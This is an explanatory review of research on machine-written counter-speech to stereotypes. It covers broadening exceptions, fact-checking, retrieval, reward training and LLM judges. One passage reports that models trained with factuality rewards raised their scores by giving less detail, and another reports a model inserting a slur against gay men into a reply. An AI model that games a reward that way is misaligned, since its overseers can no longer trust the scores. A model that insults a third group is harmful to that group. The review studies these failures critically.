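Both replies reduce the gap by the same amount, but only the second improves the reader's opinion of the target group. The first just makes the reader think worse of the other group. If the target group has 100 members and the other group has 900, the first reply raises the number of people the reader suspects of drinking too much from 120 to 165.

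A smaller gap between the two estimates can still help. An employer choosing between a Scottish and an American applicant may rely on that gap, so narrowing it makes the choice a little fairer. Allaway and colleagues argue that people use stereotypes as mental shortcuts, which become less useful once people see how many others have the trait. Someone who thinks vanity is a female trait, for instance, will wrongly assume that a man isn't vain. But a landlord considering a single Scottish applicant has nobody to compare them with, and still has the 30% in mind.

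A reply that says everyone has the trait can likewise raise readers' estimates of how common it is outside the original group, but it spreads the suspicion over people in general, so the suspicion doesn't fall on one particular group.

The gap between two groups can also be misleading in tests of language models. Stepanova and colleagues looked at how likely a model is to continue "Boys" or "Girls" with "are good at math". They used average log-probabilities, for which a number closer to zero means a likelier continuation. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored −3.15 for boys and −2.82 for girls:

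−3.15 − (−2.82) = −0.33

The negative result suggests that the model associates mathematical ability with girls. But for "are bad at math" the scores were −3.26 for boys and −2.78 for girls:

−3.26 − (−2.78) = −0.48

By the same reasoning, the model also associates being bad at maths with girls. Both continuations are simply likelier after "Girls". Stepanova and colleagues therefore subtract the second gap from the first:

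−0.33 − (−0.48) = 0.15

The positive result means that the model leans slightly towards the usual stereotype that boys are better at maths. Depending on the model and language, 17% to 30% of the stereotypes tested showed such a contradiction. The experiments tested models, not readers, but anyone who judges a reply only by the gap between two groups could make a similar mistake.

### What ChatGPT wrote instead

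The templates always produce the type of reply that the programmer wants, but ChatGPT usually did not. When Fraser and colleagues asked it for broadening exceptions to 18 stereotypes, over 70% of the replies were wrong. Nejadgholi and colleagues repeated the request for 20 stereotypes about men and women. They rejected 16 of the 20 broadening exceptions, but 2 of the 20 universals.

ChatGPT usually wrote a universal, a statement about people in general, rather than a broadening exception. A broadening exception to "Rich people are greedy" would be an example of a greedy poor person. ChatGPT instead wrote that greed "is not exclusive to the rich" and that people of every socioeconomic status can be selfish.

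Fraser and colleagues think the reason is that suitable examples are hard to produce, while Nejadgholi and colleagues speculate that ChatGPT was avoiding negative statements about particular groups. Neither explanation fits all the cases. For a stereotype about women, men are the obvious other group. And when the stereotype was the flattering one that women are natural caretakers, ChatGPT still wrote about nurturing people "regardless of gender", although it could have praised caring men without saying anything negative.

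The wording of the prompts may be a simpler explanation. To get exceptions, the teams asked ChatGPT to broaden the statement "to include other groups that have this trait". To get universals, they replaced "other groups" with "all people". Neither prompt included an example or an instruction to name a group, so a universal was a reasonable response to both. Both teams used the same prompts and GPT-3.5, so the second result does little to rule this explanation out.

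These studies provide little evidence of how people judge a machine-written broadening exception, because so many of the replies were wrong. In the study by Fraser and colleagues, at most five of the 18 replies were eligible for effectiveness ratings, and Nejadgholi and colleagues dropped the whole category from their survey. The templates of Allaway and colleagues and the handwritten statements of Mun and colleagues provide better evidence.

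GPT-4 may have mentioned other groups more often. In the study by Mun and colleagues, GPT-4 classified 56.6% of its own uninstructed replies to ChangeMyView posts as mentioning alternate groups, compared with 61.4% of the comments that had earned a delta. These figures are rough. GPT-4's F1 score for this category was 0.60, and the researchers noticed that it sometimes counted the mere mention of another group. One GPT-4 reply said gay people's preferences were as diverse as those "in any other community", which mentions other communities without attaching a bad trait to them.

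The universals that ChatGPT writes also vary a good deal. Kiritchenko and colleagues used five in their experiment, all in defence of women, and they make different points:

- Against "Women are emotionally unstable", the reply was that people of all genders can be unstable. This is a true broadening universal.
- Against "Women do not drive well", it was that gender does not determine driving ability. This denies a cause and does not spread the trait to anyone.
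- Against "Women are dependent", it was that relying on others is "a human trait". This makes the trait sound normal, so it no longer counts against women.
- Against "Women are not very assertive", it was that assertiveness varies between individuals and is not exclusive to one gender. This concerns the opposite of the trait, and leaves open whether women have less of it on average.

The fifth, the reply about people who struggle with science, does not really answer the stereotype. A program that requests "a universal" may get any of these replies. The reply about driving is the best model because it contradicts the idea that women drive badly by nature without suggesting that anyone else drives badly.

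### Which groups newer models will criticise

No one seems to have published a repeat of the ChatGPT test with newer models. In the study by Damo and colleagues, Ministral 3 brought a slur against gay men into a defence of women, which shows that at least one newer model can produce a broadening exception unprompted. This single example doesn't show how often that happens.

Studies of refusals offer indirect evidence about which groups a model will insult. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 800 malicious requests with a blank for the group, filled the blank with 41 groups, and sent the requests to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. All three models refused especially often for Jews, Muslims and Mexicans, and two of them also did so for Ethiopians. They refused least often for groups such as Americans, Canadians, the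 French, Christians and Taoists.

This partly resembles the rule of Allaway and colleagues, since models that readily insult Americans and Christians might also name them in a reply. But the models also readily insult Taoists, who are not generally seen as an oppressing group. Most of the models insulted women about as readily as men, and both much more often than transgender people, while GPT-4o showed no significant differences by gender. A builder therefore can't rely on refusals to stop a reply from saying that women have the trait.

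Refusal rates also change when a request is about people who belong to two groups. When the models often refused requests about one group but seldom about the other, as with Mexican men, the rate for the combination usually fell between the two. Adding a transgender identity to a nationality or religion often raised the refusal rate considerably. The models therefore gave some extra protection to certain people in two groups, which a template that names only "men" cannot do.

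In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) asked five models for jokes by a member of one group about another, then swapped the two groups. The models refused more often when the speaker belonged to the more privileged group. On average, four of the models refused 71% of jokes by Americans about Chinese people and 41% of the reverse. The gap was smaller for religion, with 73% refusals for jokes by Christians about Muslims and 60% for the reverse. The fifth model, Grok 4, refused at nearly the same rate in both directions for most pairs, but still refused jokes by white people about Black people 25 percentage points more often than the reverse.

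Both studies used openly hostile or comic requests. A request for counter-speech sounds well-meant, so it may get past the same safeguards. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may refuse at different rates. Still, the differences between models are a good reason to state in the prompt which groups the reply may name, or that it may name none.

### Should a reply make general claims about groups at all?

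Philosophers disagree about whether people should use generics about social groups, even with good intentions. Leslie, who co-wrote both the Allaway and Mun papers, is among the critics and recommends making fewer generic claims about racial, ethnic and religious groups. This advice rules out the reply "Americans are drunkards". "Americans can also be drunkards" is better, but it still sorts drinkers by nationality. A universal such as "Lots of people drink too much" avoids this because it mentions no nationality.

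The philosopher Sally Haslanger objects to generics such as "women are submissive" because of the explanation they suggest. Someone who hears this one will tend to infer that women are submissive because of something about women. Even if many women do behave submissively, the inference may be false, because they may do so under social pressure. Haslanger thinks that people should reject such a claim even when they can't deny the behaviour it describes. The reply "Men can also be submissive" doesn't do this, since it doesn't dispute the explanation. A better reply would be "Women often give way because they are penalised when they don't", though the writer would then need evidence for it.

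Saul doubts that generics do special damage and sees no good reason yet to avoid them in particular. The statement by Mun and colleagues that "many men can also be shallow" supports this view. It has a quantifier ("many") and a softened verb ("can be"), but it still attaches shallowness to men. A program that filtered out only plain generics such as "Men are shallow" would miss it. A writer following Saul would look at what the whole sentence suggests about the group, whatever its grammar.

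Others defend some generics about social groups because they can serve good causes. "Women are underpaid" is short and memorable, and like a stereotype, it points to a general pattern without dwelling on exceptions. But an opponent can try to discredit it by mentioning one well-paid woman, so some of these defenders advise using such claims only in certain contexts.

This advice matters for automatic replies, which often appear beneath hostile posts. "Scots are sober" is a poor answer to "Scots are drunkards" because anyone can respond with a story about a drunken Scot. Stories about sober Scots do much less to weaken the original stereotype, as Leslie's account would predict. A story about one drunk wouldn't refute "Most Scots are not heavy drinkers", but a program should post that claim only if it has figures to support it.

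## Checking the facts and examples in a reply

A program can write "Lots of people can be drunkards" without any facts about Scotland, but it needs them to name sober Scots or say how many Scots don't drink. The earliest systems relied on what a language model had learned in training and did little to check it. Later systems fetch documents before writing, or use a model trained to keep to the evidence it is given.

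### Names from a language model

To build their direct exceptions, Allaway and colleagues had GPT-3 list possible members of the target group, scored each one with a second program, and put the three with the highest scores in the reply.

In the first stage, GPT-3 received a sample list for men and continued with a list for the target group. The sample list contained Barack Obama, Sherlock Holmes, Usain Bolt, Ryan Reynolds and Stephen Hawking. Sherlock Holmes is fictional, so the prompt implied that the examples need not be real people. The list was headed "Consider the following groups of men", although it contained individuals. This may be why "Kenyan marathon runners" appeared among the individual Ethiopians.

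GPT-3 stayed close to these samples. Its reply to "Black people don't work" named Obama and Bolt, who were both in the prompt, and the dancer Misty Copeland. The sample subgroups included businessmen, male athletes and male movie stars, and its reply to "Women are sex objects" listed businesswomen, female athletes and female movie stars.

The researchers filtered out suggestions that merely repeated the target group's name. The filter didn't catch "all muslims", which the system gave as one of its exceptions to "Muslims are terrorists". The claim that all Muslims are exceptions is literally false, since a few Muslims are terrorists, and a whole group can't be an exception to a statement about itself.

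The second stage used a truth discriminator, a program that estimates how likely an exception is to be true and relevant. It came from *Penguins Don't Fly* (2022), a paper on generics and their exceptions that Allaway wrote with other colleagues. Identifying penguins as an exception to "birds fly" is rather different from checking a fact about a particular person, such as where Michael Jackson came from.

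The form of the exceptions may explain why the system didn't reject Jackson. The template combines a member of the group with a denial of the trait, which gives "Michael Jackson is not dirty", a sentence that doesn't mention Ethiopia. If the discriminator scored it in that form, the sentence could get a high score regardless of Jackson's nationality, and no other step checked his nationality. The system also ranked the candidates without requiring a minimum score, so three bad candidates could still fill the reply.

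Allaway and colleagues suggest another cause. Language models learn stereotypes from their training text, so they may have difficulty naming relevant people who don't fit them. Current models contain far more factual information than GPT-3 and are unlikely to call Jackson an Ethiopian. They are more likely to make mistakes about less famous people, which readers are less likely to notice.

### Traits that nobody can check

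A direct exception makes up to three claims: the person exists, belongs to the target group and lacks the trait. A biography can usually settle the first two. Whether anything can settle the third depends on the trait. It is easy to show that Usain Bolt has worked, but harder to show that someone isn't a drunkard unless they have spoken publicly about not drinking.

In reply to "Women are vain", the system proposed Taylor Swift, Sarah Palin and Scarlett Johansson as women who are not vain. No record could confirm this, and their admirers and critics would disagree about it. "Sex object" is even less suitable for this kind of reply, because it describes how other people regard a woman. More knowledge or a better discriminator would not help with such traits, so a program should dispute the generalisation in some way other than naming exceptions.

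A correct example can also be insulting. The system's reply about terrorism named Malala Yousafzai, the campaigner for girls' education whom a Taliban gunman shot when she was 15, as someone who is not a terrorist. This is true, but saying it implies that there was some doubt.

Citing a subgroup as a counterexample avoids the risk of getting a person's biography wrong, but subgroups are often poor evidence against a stereotype. "Black businessmen work" is true almost by definition, and so is the claim that Scottish babies are not drunkards, so neither gives someone who believes the stereotype much reason to reconsider. "Muslim businessmen are not terrorists" is more informative, but it is another general claim about a very large number of people. Readers may also wonder why the writer defended only the businessmen.

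### Figures that sound right

Readers can easily recognise Michael Jackson as a mistake, but a false percentage looks just like a true one. Fraser and colleagues first asked whether each of ChatGPT's replies was believable, because checking the truth takes a long time and is sometimes impossible, and because they expected most users not to check.

The four raters agreed completely on more than 95% of the replies, and after discussion they found only one unbelievable, which claimed that women are less likely than men to give unpaid care to relatives. The researchers then checked the counter-facts and direct exceptions as well as they could, and found that about 40% of the counter-facts were wrong or impossible to verify.

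This figure comes from only a few dozen replies and combines false claims with untraceable ones, some of which may have been true. But it shows that asking people whether a reply sounds right is a very weak check. Newer models can still produce untraceable statistics, such as Ministral 3's claim that women reinvest 90% of their earnings in their families and communities.

Whether people find a reply plausible also depends on whether they find it agreeable. In the study by Nejadgholi and colleagues, participants often rated the same replies as both implausible and offensive (the correlation was 0.32). Women rejected counter-facts defending men as offensive or implausible much more often than counter-facts defending women. Some of the claims defending men were dubious, so the women may have been right, but we cannot tell from their ratings whether they were objecting to an error or an insult.

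One claim that Fraser and colleagues tried to check was "9.3% of Jewish households live in poverty". It gives no country, year or definition of poverty, though the decimal makes it sound precise. Poverty can be defined by a fixed income or by a share of the country's typical income. The claim could be right for one city in one year and badly wrong elsewhere. ChatGPT rarely gave a source, so the researchers often couldn't tell which place or year a figure referred to.

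### Less than 0.1% of two billion

The claim that less than 0.1% of Muslims had been involved in terrorism shows what a vague figure can do. There are about two billion Muslims, roughly a quarter of the world's population:

2,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 2,000,000

The reply therefore allows for nearly two million Muslims with some involvement in terrorism. A hostile reader could quote it as an admission that there are that many.

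Suppose the true total were 100,000 (an invented number). The share would then be 0.005%, and "less than 0.1%" would still be correct, even though 0.1% is 20 times the true share. The words "less than" make the claim hard to refute, as "can" does in "Americans can also be drunkards".

The rest of the sentence is also unclear. "Terrorism-related activities" could mean planting a bomb, sending money or sharing a video, and the reply gives no time period. ChatGPT attributed the figure to a study by the University of North Carolina but gave no author, title or year. If that study exists and covered only one country, applying its result to Muslims everywhere would be another mistake.

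A program could avoid most of this by giving a count for a particular country and period, with the definition the source used. It might also leave out figures altogether, since someone who believes that Muslims are terrorists may be thinking of a few attacks, and even an accurate percentage keeps the discussion on how many Muslims are dangerous.

### When the figure concerns two groups

When a reply defends one group by comparing it with another, a false comparison can harm the second group. ChatGPT claimed that men give and volunteer more than women, and attributed this to DoSomething.org. The claim is doubtful, at least on volunteering, because American government surveys have repeatedly found that women volunteer at a higher rate than men. If the claim is false, the reply defended men by wrongly presenting women as less generous.

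ChatGPT again named an organisation instead of giving a citation in its reply to "Men are uncomfortable with intimacy". It said that, according to a study by the American Psychological Association, men had reported higher levels of emotional and physical intimacy than women. The association publishes many journals, so its name alone isn't enough to identify a particular study.

Neither reply needed to compare men with women. "Men don't care for others" is a claim about men, so a figure for the men who volunteer would answer it. A program that also mentions women has to verify two figures and check that they were measured the same way.

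### Fetching documents before writing

Retrieval-augmented generation supplies a language model with documents for the purpose and has it write from them. Damo, Cabrio and Villata (2025), in *Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts*, built such a system on 32,792 documents from the United Nations and the European Union. For each hateful post, it works in three steps:

1. A search program finds the three paragraphs most similar to the post, out of about 3.2 million.
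2. A language model summarises each paragraph.
3. The same model writes a reply of at most two sentences, using the post and the summaries.

The program keeps each source document's identifier so that someone can trace a claim afterwards. The researchers tried four fairly small models and three search methods on 5,003 hateful posts.

Researchers checked the replies with natural language inference, using a model to estimate whether the evidence that the system had fetched supported each reply, contradicted it or did neither. Replies from the best combination, which used GPT-4o-mini, had an average probability of 0.31 for support, 0.04 for contradiction and 0.65 for neither.

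The low figure for contradiction is encouraging, but the large "neither" category is a problem because it covers both appeals to human dignity, which need no evidence, and invented statistics on subjects the documents don't mention. The researchers acknowledge this and say the scores do not measure hallucination directly, although they later refer to "very low hallucination rates". They gave no such scores for replies written without documents, so this test can't show whether the documents reduced the number of false claims.

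Twenty-six volunteers also rated replies to 10 posts. On factuality, which had a scale from 1 to 3, all four models did better with documents:

| Model | Without documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.14 | 2.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.89 | 2.41 |
| Command-R 7B | 1.85 | 2.25 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.77 | 2.16 |

The volunteers judged whether a reply added accurate factual information. A reply with no facts would therefore score badly even if it contained no errors, and some of the improvement may come from having more facts. Each volunteer rated 90 replies, so they probably didn't look up every claim. Volunteers who belonged to one of the targeted groups gave lower scores than the others (2.25 against 2.50 for replies with documents). They may have known more about the subject, but the sample is too small to tell.

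The researchers overstate their case when they say that their choice of sources eliminates the risk of misinformation from the web. The United Nations library contains resolutions and statements by campaigning organisations, which often argue for a position, and some of the documents date from 2000. Coverage is also uneven, as the library supplied 8,040 documents under the heading of women but only 406 for Muslims and 178 for Jews.

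A language model used as a judge chose these replies over those of an earlier system, which used news articles and web searches, in 962 of 1,697 comparisons (57%). For posts about Jews, the share was exactly half. Each choice was based on accuracy, helpfulness, relevance and detail together, so even a clear win would not show that the replies were more accurate.

The summaries can also introduce errors. If a summary drops the year, country or definition that came with a figure, the reply can't restore it. Language models rated replies written from summaries as more persuasive and more grammatical than replies written from full paragraphs, but none of the ratings tested whether the summaries had kept these details.

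### Searching the web for evidence

Nath, Kumar and Chakraborty (2026), in *Counter with Evidence!*, used web searches instead of a fixed collection. Their system, FIRE, runs two small language models in sequence. The first identifies the target group and classifies the post as misinformation, a conspiracy theory, a stereotype, dehumanising language or hatred without a factual claim. For the first three types, it also writes a search query. The second model writes a reply from the search results and from similar examples in the researchers' collection.

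This division of labour makes sense because a program can't fact-check "Muslims are disgusting". But the search then depends on the first model, which chose the right type 70.3% of the time in a test on 482 posts. Confusing a stereotype with misinformation does little harm because both lead to a search, but if the first model classifies a stereotype as mere hatred, the second model gets no search results.

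FIRE scored 0.969 out of 1 for factuality. The score comes from another language model, which estimates whether the evidence collected for the post supports the reply. Without web search, FIRE scored 0.832, and the best rival model scored 0.810.

The comparison favours FIRE because the researchers scored its rivals against evidence for the post that the rivals weren't given. If that evidence is about crime among immigrants in Germany, a rival that replies with a correct figure for Canada loses points because the evidence doesn't support it. Some rivals did receive evidence, but it belonged to a similar post in the collection. The drop from 0.969 to 0.832 is more informative because it compares FIRE with itself, though it also partly measures whether the model was given the right documents.

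FIRE's published score of 0.969 is almost 20% higher than the best rival's 0.810, but the researchers describe it as about 12% higher. Four of the six fine-tuned rivals have exactly the same figure for factuality as for the accuracy of their categories, which looks like a copying error.

The researchers checked the websites behind 100 search results by hand. They classified 58 as institutional or academic, 34 as mainstream sources such as Wikipedia, 6 as social media and 2 as potentially unreliable. This check helps assess where the evidence comes from, but not whether the reply reports it correctly.

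One of the sample replies that the researchers gave to some of the rival models misreports a good source. It responds to a post that accuses the Democratic Party of wanting to destroy the United States. The evidence is that the party "states its mission" is to support working families. The reply leaves out "states" and so presents the party's description of itself as fact.

### Training a model to keep to its evidence

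The systems above leave their language models unchanged and give them better material. *F2RL* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) also trains the model that writes the reply. A language model first proposes several counter-claims and votes for the best. The system then searches Wikipedia for passages that support the chosen claim, and the writing model turns the claim and the passages into a reply.

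Training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a numerical reward for each answer and adjusts itself to earn more. There are two rewards. One is for faithfulness: the reply should rebut the post, keep to the chosen claim and make use of the evidence. The other is for factuality. To calculate it, a program breaks the reply into small claims, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object. A second program estimates how likely each passage is to support each claim, and the reward is the average over all pairs:

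factuality reward = sum of the support scores ÷ (number of passages × number of claims)

Scoring the parts of a reply separately is clearly better than scoring it as a whole, because an invented figure can no longer go unnoticed beside a true sentence. But averaging the scores has a drawback, as an example with hypothetical scores shows.

| Claim in the reply | Support from passage A | Support from passage B |
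|---|---|---|
| The charity raises money every year | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| The money pays for schools | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Each claim has strong support from one passage, but the reward is only 0.5:

(0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.9) ÷ 4 = 0.5

If the reply made a single vague claim that both passages supported at 0.9, its reward would be 0.9. If it instead kept its existing claims and added an invented one that scored 0.1 against each passage, its reward would fall from 0.5 to about 0.37. The reward therefore discourages invention, as it should, but also discourages drawing different facts from different sources. Using the best score for each claim would avoid the second effect.

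*Learning to Reason for Factuality* describes a related problem with long answers. When researchers used automatic factuality scores directly as a reward, models raised their scores without becoming more accurate, for example by giving less detail. The paper also notes that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, often invent substantially more in long answers than other models do. The problem may be smaller for replies to stereotypes because they are short, but losing even a little detail can turn a short reply into a vague denunciation. The faithfulness reward in F2RL should help prevent this, because it favours replies that use the evidence.

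In experiments on three collections of hateful posts, F2RL outperformed the strong systems the researchers compared it with. Their main example is a reply to the claim that Jews are cheap and greedy. An unchecked model might answer that Jews donate $100 billion a year, which the researchers give as a typical invention. F2RL instead cites the Jewish Federations of North America, which raise and distribute more than $3 billion a year.

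The figure has a source, but the reply also calls Jewish donations "a significant portion of the overall giving in the United States". Americans give more than $500 billion a year to charity, so $3 billion is about 0.6% at most. Jews also give through other organisations, so the larger claim may be true, but this evidence doesn't show it. Answering this stereotype by talking about billions of dollars is also a problem because "Jewish people are wealthy" is itself a stereotype, one of the 18 that Fraser and colleagues used.

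### Making replies more persuasive

Kronfeld and colleagues published a system in 2026 that improves replies over as many as 25 rounds without checking their facts. It answers pro-Russian claims about the war in Ukraine, such as the claim that Ukrainians are Nazis. One language model writes a reply, and 18 others imitate real pro-Russian users and score it. Two more models then summarise the criticism and revise the instructions for the next round. The system has separate versions for persuasiveness, emotional effect and how likely people are to share the reply.

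Two human judges preferred replies written with the revised instructions in more than 80% of comparisons. Simulated users rated the persuasiveness of the pro-Russian claims at 91 out of 100 when they saw no reply, 57 after a reply from an ordinary model, and 50 after a revised reply. Both results measure the replies' effect on an audience, and a false reply could have the same effect.

Some of the techniques make false impressions more likely. To find the best starting point, the researchers had people compare combinations of rhetorical technique and style. Card stacking in a metaphorical style did best for sharing, and fear-mongering in an empathic style did best for emotional effect. Card stacking means presenting only the evidence for one side, so a reply that uses it can mislead even if every statement in it is true.

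Kronfeld and colleagues say that factuality was not one of their goals and that they did not verify individual replies. They argue that the risk is limited because each reply refutes a particular claim rather than making free-standing assertions. But refuting a claim often requires a fact, as it did when a ChatGPT reply needed a figure about Muslims and terrorism. Their safety test measured toxicity, insults, threats and offensive language, so a polite falsehood would pass. They suggest adding a reward for factuality or a check against documents.

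Hackenburg and others found in 2025 that language models can become more persuasive through how they select and frame information, and that this may make them less accurate. If a counter-speech system scores replies on how convincing they sound and doesn't penalize errors, its revisions may keep errors that make a reply more persuasive. A builder could require every revised reply to pass a fact-check before it receives a score for persuasiveness.

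### What the scores compare

Words such as "truth" and "factuality" refer to quite different comparisons in different methods. The last column of the table gives an example of an error that each method could miss.

| Work | What receives a score | What it is compared with | Possible missed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allaway and colleagues | Each proposed exception | What the discriminator learned in training | The person belongs to another group |
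| Fraser and colleagues, before their fact-check | The reply | What four raters found believable | An invented but modest percentage |
| Damo, Cabrio and Villata, automatic test | The reply | The documents the system fetched | A figure on which the documents are silent |
| Nath and colleagues | The reply | Evidence collected for the post | A supported fact that doesn't answer the post |
| *F2RL* | Each small claim in the reply | Each Wikipedia passage | An unfair comparison taken from a passage |
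| Kronfeld and colleagues | The reply | The reactions of simulated users | Any falsehood those users find convincing |

The fact-check by Fraser and colleagues, which came after the ratings in the table, was the only method meant to check whether the claims in the replies were true. It was also the slowest, and it left some claims unresolved.

### Supported by a source and still unfair

A source can support a comparison between groups that is nevertheless unfair. Take the reply that women have fewer accidents than men, and suppose a program finds a report with these invented figures:

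| | Accidents | Distance driven | Accidents per million km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 600 | 60 million km | 10 |
| Women | 400 | 32 million km | 12.5 |

The report supports the reply, since 400 is less than 600, and an inference model would give it a high score. But the men drove almost twice as far, so the women had more accidents per kilometre. Other figures could reverse this result. The program has to check what the numbers are a share of, and none of the automatic scores in the table does this reliably. If the fetched passage omits the distances, a program that compares the reply only with that passage cannot detect the problem.

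A sourced fact can also fail to rebut a claim. The researchers gave some of FIRE's rivals another sample reply, which answers the claim that a small Jewish elite rules the world. One of its points is that Jews make up about 0.2% of the world's population. That is correct, but someone who believes in a small elite will see no contradiction.

FIRE's own reply to "No Muslims are compatible with any Western society" has a subtler fault. It names Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, who is a real person, a Muslim and a good counterexample to a claim about all Muslims. But it says that he "has integrated into Western societies while upholding Islamic values". Khan was born in London, and this wording presents him as an outsider who has managed to fit in, which is close to what the post assumed about Muslims. The researchers present this reply as better than a rival's, and they are right about the choice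 of example, but the reply needed only Khan's name and office.

### An order for checking

A person or program can catch most factual errors by working through a reply in this order:

1. **Split the reply into separate claims.** A direct exception usually contains at least two, that the person belongs to the group and that the person lacks the trait. Mentioning a study adds the claim that the study exists and found this.
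2. **Trace each claim to a source that someone can open.** The name of a university or charity is not enough. The source should be the original report where possible, because a summary may have lost something.
3. **Confirm the place, date and definition.** The reply should state them if the figure would be different elsewhere or in another year. For a comparison, both groups need the same definition and a suitable base, such as distance driven.
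4. **Delete whatever nobody can trace, and read the rest again.** Deleting a figure may leave a conclusion without support, so that has to go as well.

The reply about men and charity claims that men are more likely than women to donate and to volunteer, and that a study by DoSomething.org found both. If nobody can find the study or another source for the figures, the program should write a different reply, because the rest of this one is only a hashtag. If the study exists, it matters whom it surveyed. DoSomething.org is an organisation for young people, so a survey of its members might support a claim about American teenagers but not about men in general.

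## Testing replies for harm to other groups

A fact-check can't detect the harm in a reply that uses accurate figures to make another group look worse. Researchers have asked people whether replies could offend someone, or had language models score them for safety and quality. Both methods catch some harmful replies, but neither reliably shows how a reply affects a group the original post didn't mention.

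### Asking people whether a reply could offend

Nejadgholi and colleagues chose ten negative stereotypes about women, such as "Women are irrational", and ten about men, such as "Men are insensitive". ChatGPT wrote a one-sentence reply to each stereotype using each of 11 strategies, for 220 replies in all. The researchers rejected 31 that used the wrong strategy or didn't counter the stereotype. They also dropped the four remaining replies that used the "broadening exceptions" strategy, because ChatGPT had failed at it so often, which left 185 replies.

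Seventy-five people in the United States, 37 men and 38 women, rated 30 replies each, so each reply was rated by an average of about six men and six women. They saw each reply with the stereotype it responded to and judged whether the reply could offend someone, whether anyone would dismiss it as unbelievable or false, and how effectively it could challenge gender stereotypes on social media.

On average, 35.8% of a reply's raters thought it could offend someone, and 16.7% thought it implausible. These are shares of raters, not of replies. Thirty-five of the 185 replies struck more than half of their raters as possibly offensive, and six struck more than half as implausible. The researchers considered none of the replies explicitly offensive, so a filter for slurs and open insults would probably have passed nearly all of them.

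Twelve raters are too few to judge a single reply precisely. If all 185 replies were equally offensive, and each rater had a 35.8% chance of finding any one of them offensive, a majority of raters would still call about 17 of them offensive by chance. The actual number was twice that, so some replies probably were worse than others. But a builder who blocked every reply that a majority found offensive would also block some acceptable replies and let some bad ones through.

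Raters found the humorous replies offensive more often than any other kind. In response to the stereotype that men need to dominate, one joke described a husband who couldn't fold a fitted sheet. Humour was also rated least effective. Counter-facts and broadening universals were rated most effective, praise and warnings of consequences scored slightly above zero, and the other strategies scored below zero. Those low-scoring strategies included empathy and denouncing, two of the three that had done best in the study by Fraser and colleagues. All four raters in that study were women, which may partly explain the difference, since women in the larger study rated denouncing 0.26 points higher than men did on a scale from −1 to 1.

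Raters tended to find offensive replies less effective, but the correlation was weak (−0.21). A builder who selects replies only by how effective people find them will therefore keep some offensive ones.

### Blaming the opposite gender

From their own reading of the replies, the researchers were concerned that blaming the opposite gender may seem confrontational or belittling. They did not mark which of the 185 replies did this, so they could not compare the offence ratings of those replies with the rest. They contrasted ChatGPT's reply about men and charity with a reply to "Women are irrational" that defended women without making men look worse, by saying that men and women make decisions with similar levels of emotion and reason.

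The women's objections to counter-facts defending men don't settle the matter either, because the survey question was only whether "someone" could feel offended, not who or why. A woman who answered yes may have thought that the reply insulted women or that men would find it patronising.

Gender is also the easiest case for this kind of test. If a study covers only men and women, a reply that brings in another group will usually name the other gender, and about half of the raters belong to it. A reply about Scots could name any of hundreds of groups, and a panel of 12 raters would include nobody from most of them.

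The ratings are public, so someone could label the replies that mention the other gender and check whether raters of that gender found them more offensive. The most useful examples would be missing, though, because the raters never saw the broadening exceptions.

### What the common scores measure

Studies of counter-speech often score replies on several scales, whose names can mislead. The table lists the six scales that Damo and colleagues used and, for each, a question that remains open even when a reply scores high.

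| Scale | What it measures | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | How many specific facts the reply gives | Are the facts true? |
| Specificity | Whether the reply addresses the post's topic, target group and claim | Which other groups does it mention? |
| Effectiveness | How likely the reply seems to reduce hateful attitudes and persuade bystanders | Does it change anyone's mind? |
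| Correctness | Grammar and fluency | Is the content correct? |
| Safety | Whether the tone is respectful and attacks ideas, not individuals | Does it politely insult another group? |
| Cogency | How strong, coherent and numerous the arguments are | Are the arguments fair to others? |

People rated the factuality of Ministral 3's English replies at an average of 2.81 out of 5 when the model had received only the post, and 4.39 when it had also received the written-out stereotype and the annotators' labels. The higher rating doesn't show that the replies were more accurate.

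More facts can even mean more errors. Suppose that one fact in ten is false. A reply with one fact then has a 10% chance of containing an error, while a reply with four has a 34% chance:

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.34

The study also used three language models as judges, which score text in place of human raters. Their instructions mentioned factual correctness but included no documents to check claims against. The judges gave the reply about abortion and criminal records 4.33 for factuality, and gave 4.67 to the reply claiming that women reinvest 90% of their earnings. Neither reply named a source for its figure.

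The safety scores are no better at detecting harm to other groups. All three judges gave 5 out of 5 to the Spanish reply that asked whether men who decide not to have children are also "faggots". They may have scored the slur as mockery of the original insult, but a gay reader could easily take it differently. The human raters for English gave the same safety score only 46% of the time, and the researchers treat those ratings as unreliable.

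Damo and colleagues also used an entailment test, in which a language-inference model estimated how likely each reply was to contradict the hateful post or to follow from it. In English, adding the stereotype and the labels raised the average contradiction score from 0.52 to 0.64 for Ministral 3, and from 0.15 to 0.49 for a Llama model. The test helps find replies that don't oppose the post at all.

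But the test compares the reply only with the original post. "The Irish are the drunkards, not the Scots" contradicts "Scots are drunkards", so it would probably score well. "Lots of people can be drunkards" doesn't strictly contradict the stereotype and would probably score worse. A builder who selected replies by this score could choose the one that insults the Irish.

### How much agreement is luck

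LLM judges are much cheaper than human raters and spare people from reading hateful posts. To test whether they can replace human raters, researchers compare their scores with people's. The simplest measure is the share of replies on which the two agree, but this is misleading when most replies are harmless.

Suppose that experts mark 10 of 100 replies as harmful. A model that calls every reply harmless agrees with them on 90, although it has found nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

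kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement depends on how often the experts and the model use each label. The experts label 90% of the replies harmless and the model labels 100% harmless, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The observed agreement is also 0.9, so kappa is 0.

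Now take a model that marks ten replies as harmful, of which only two are among the experts' ten. The two sides agree on those 2 harmful replies and on 82 harmless ones, so the observed agreement is 0.84. Chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82:

(0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

An agreement of 84% sounds good, but this model missed eight of the ten harmful replies.

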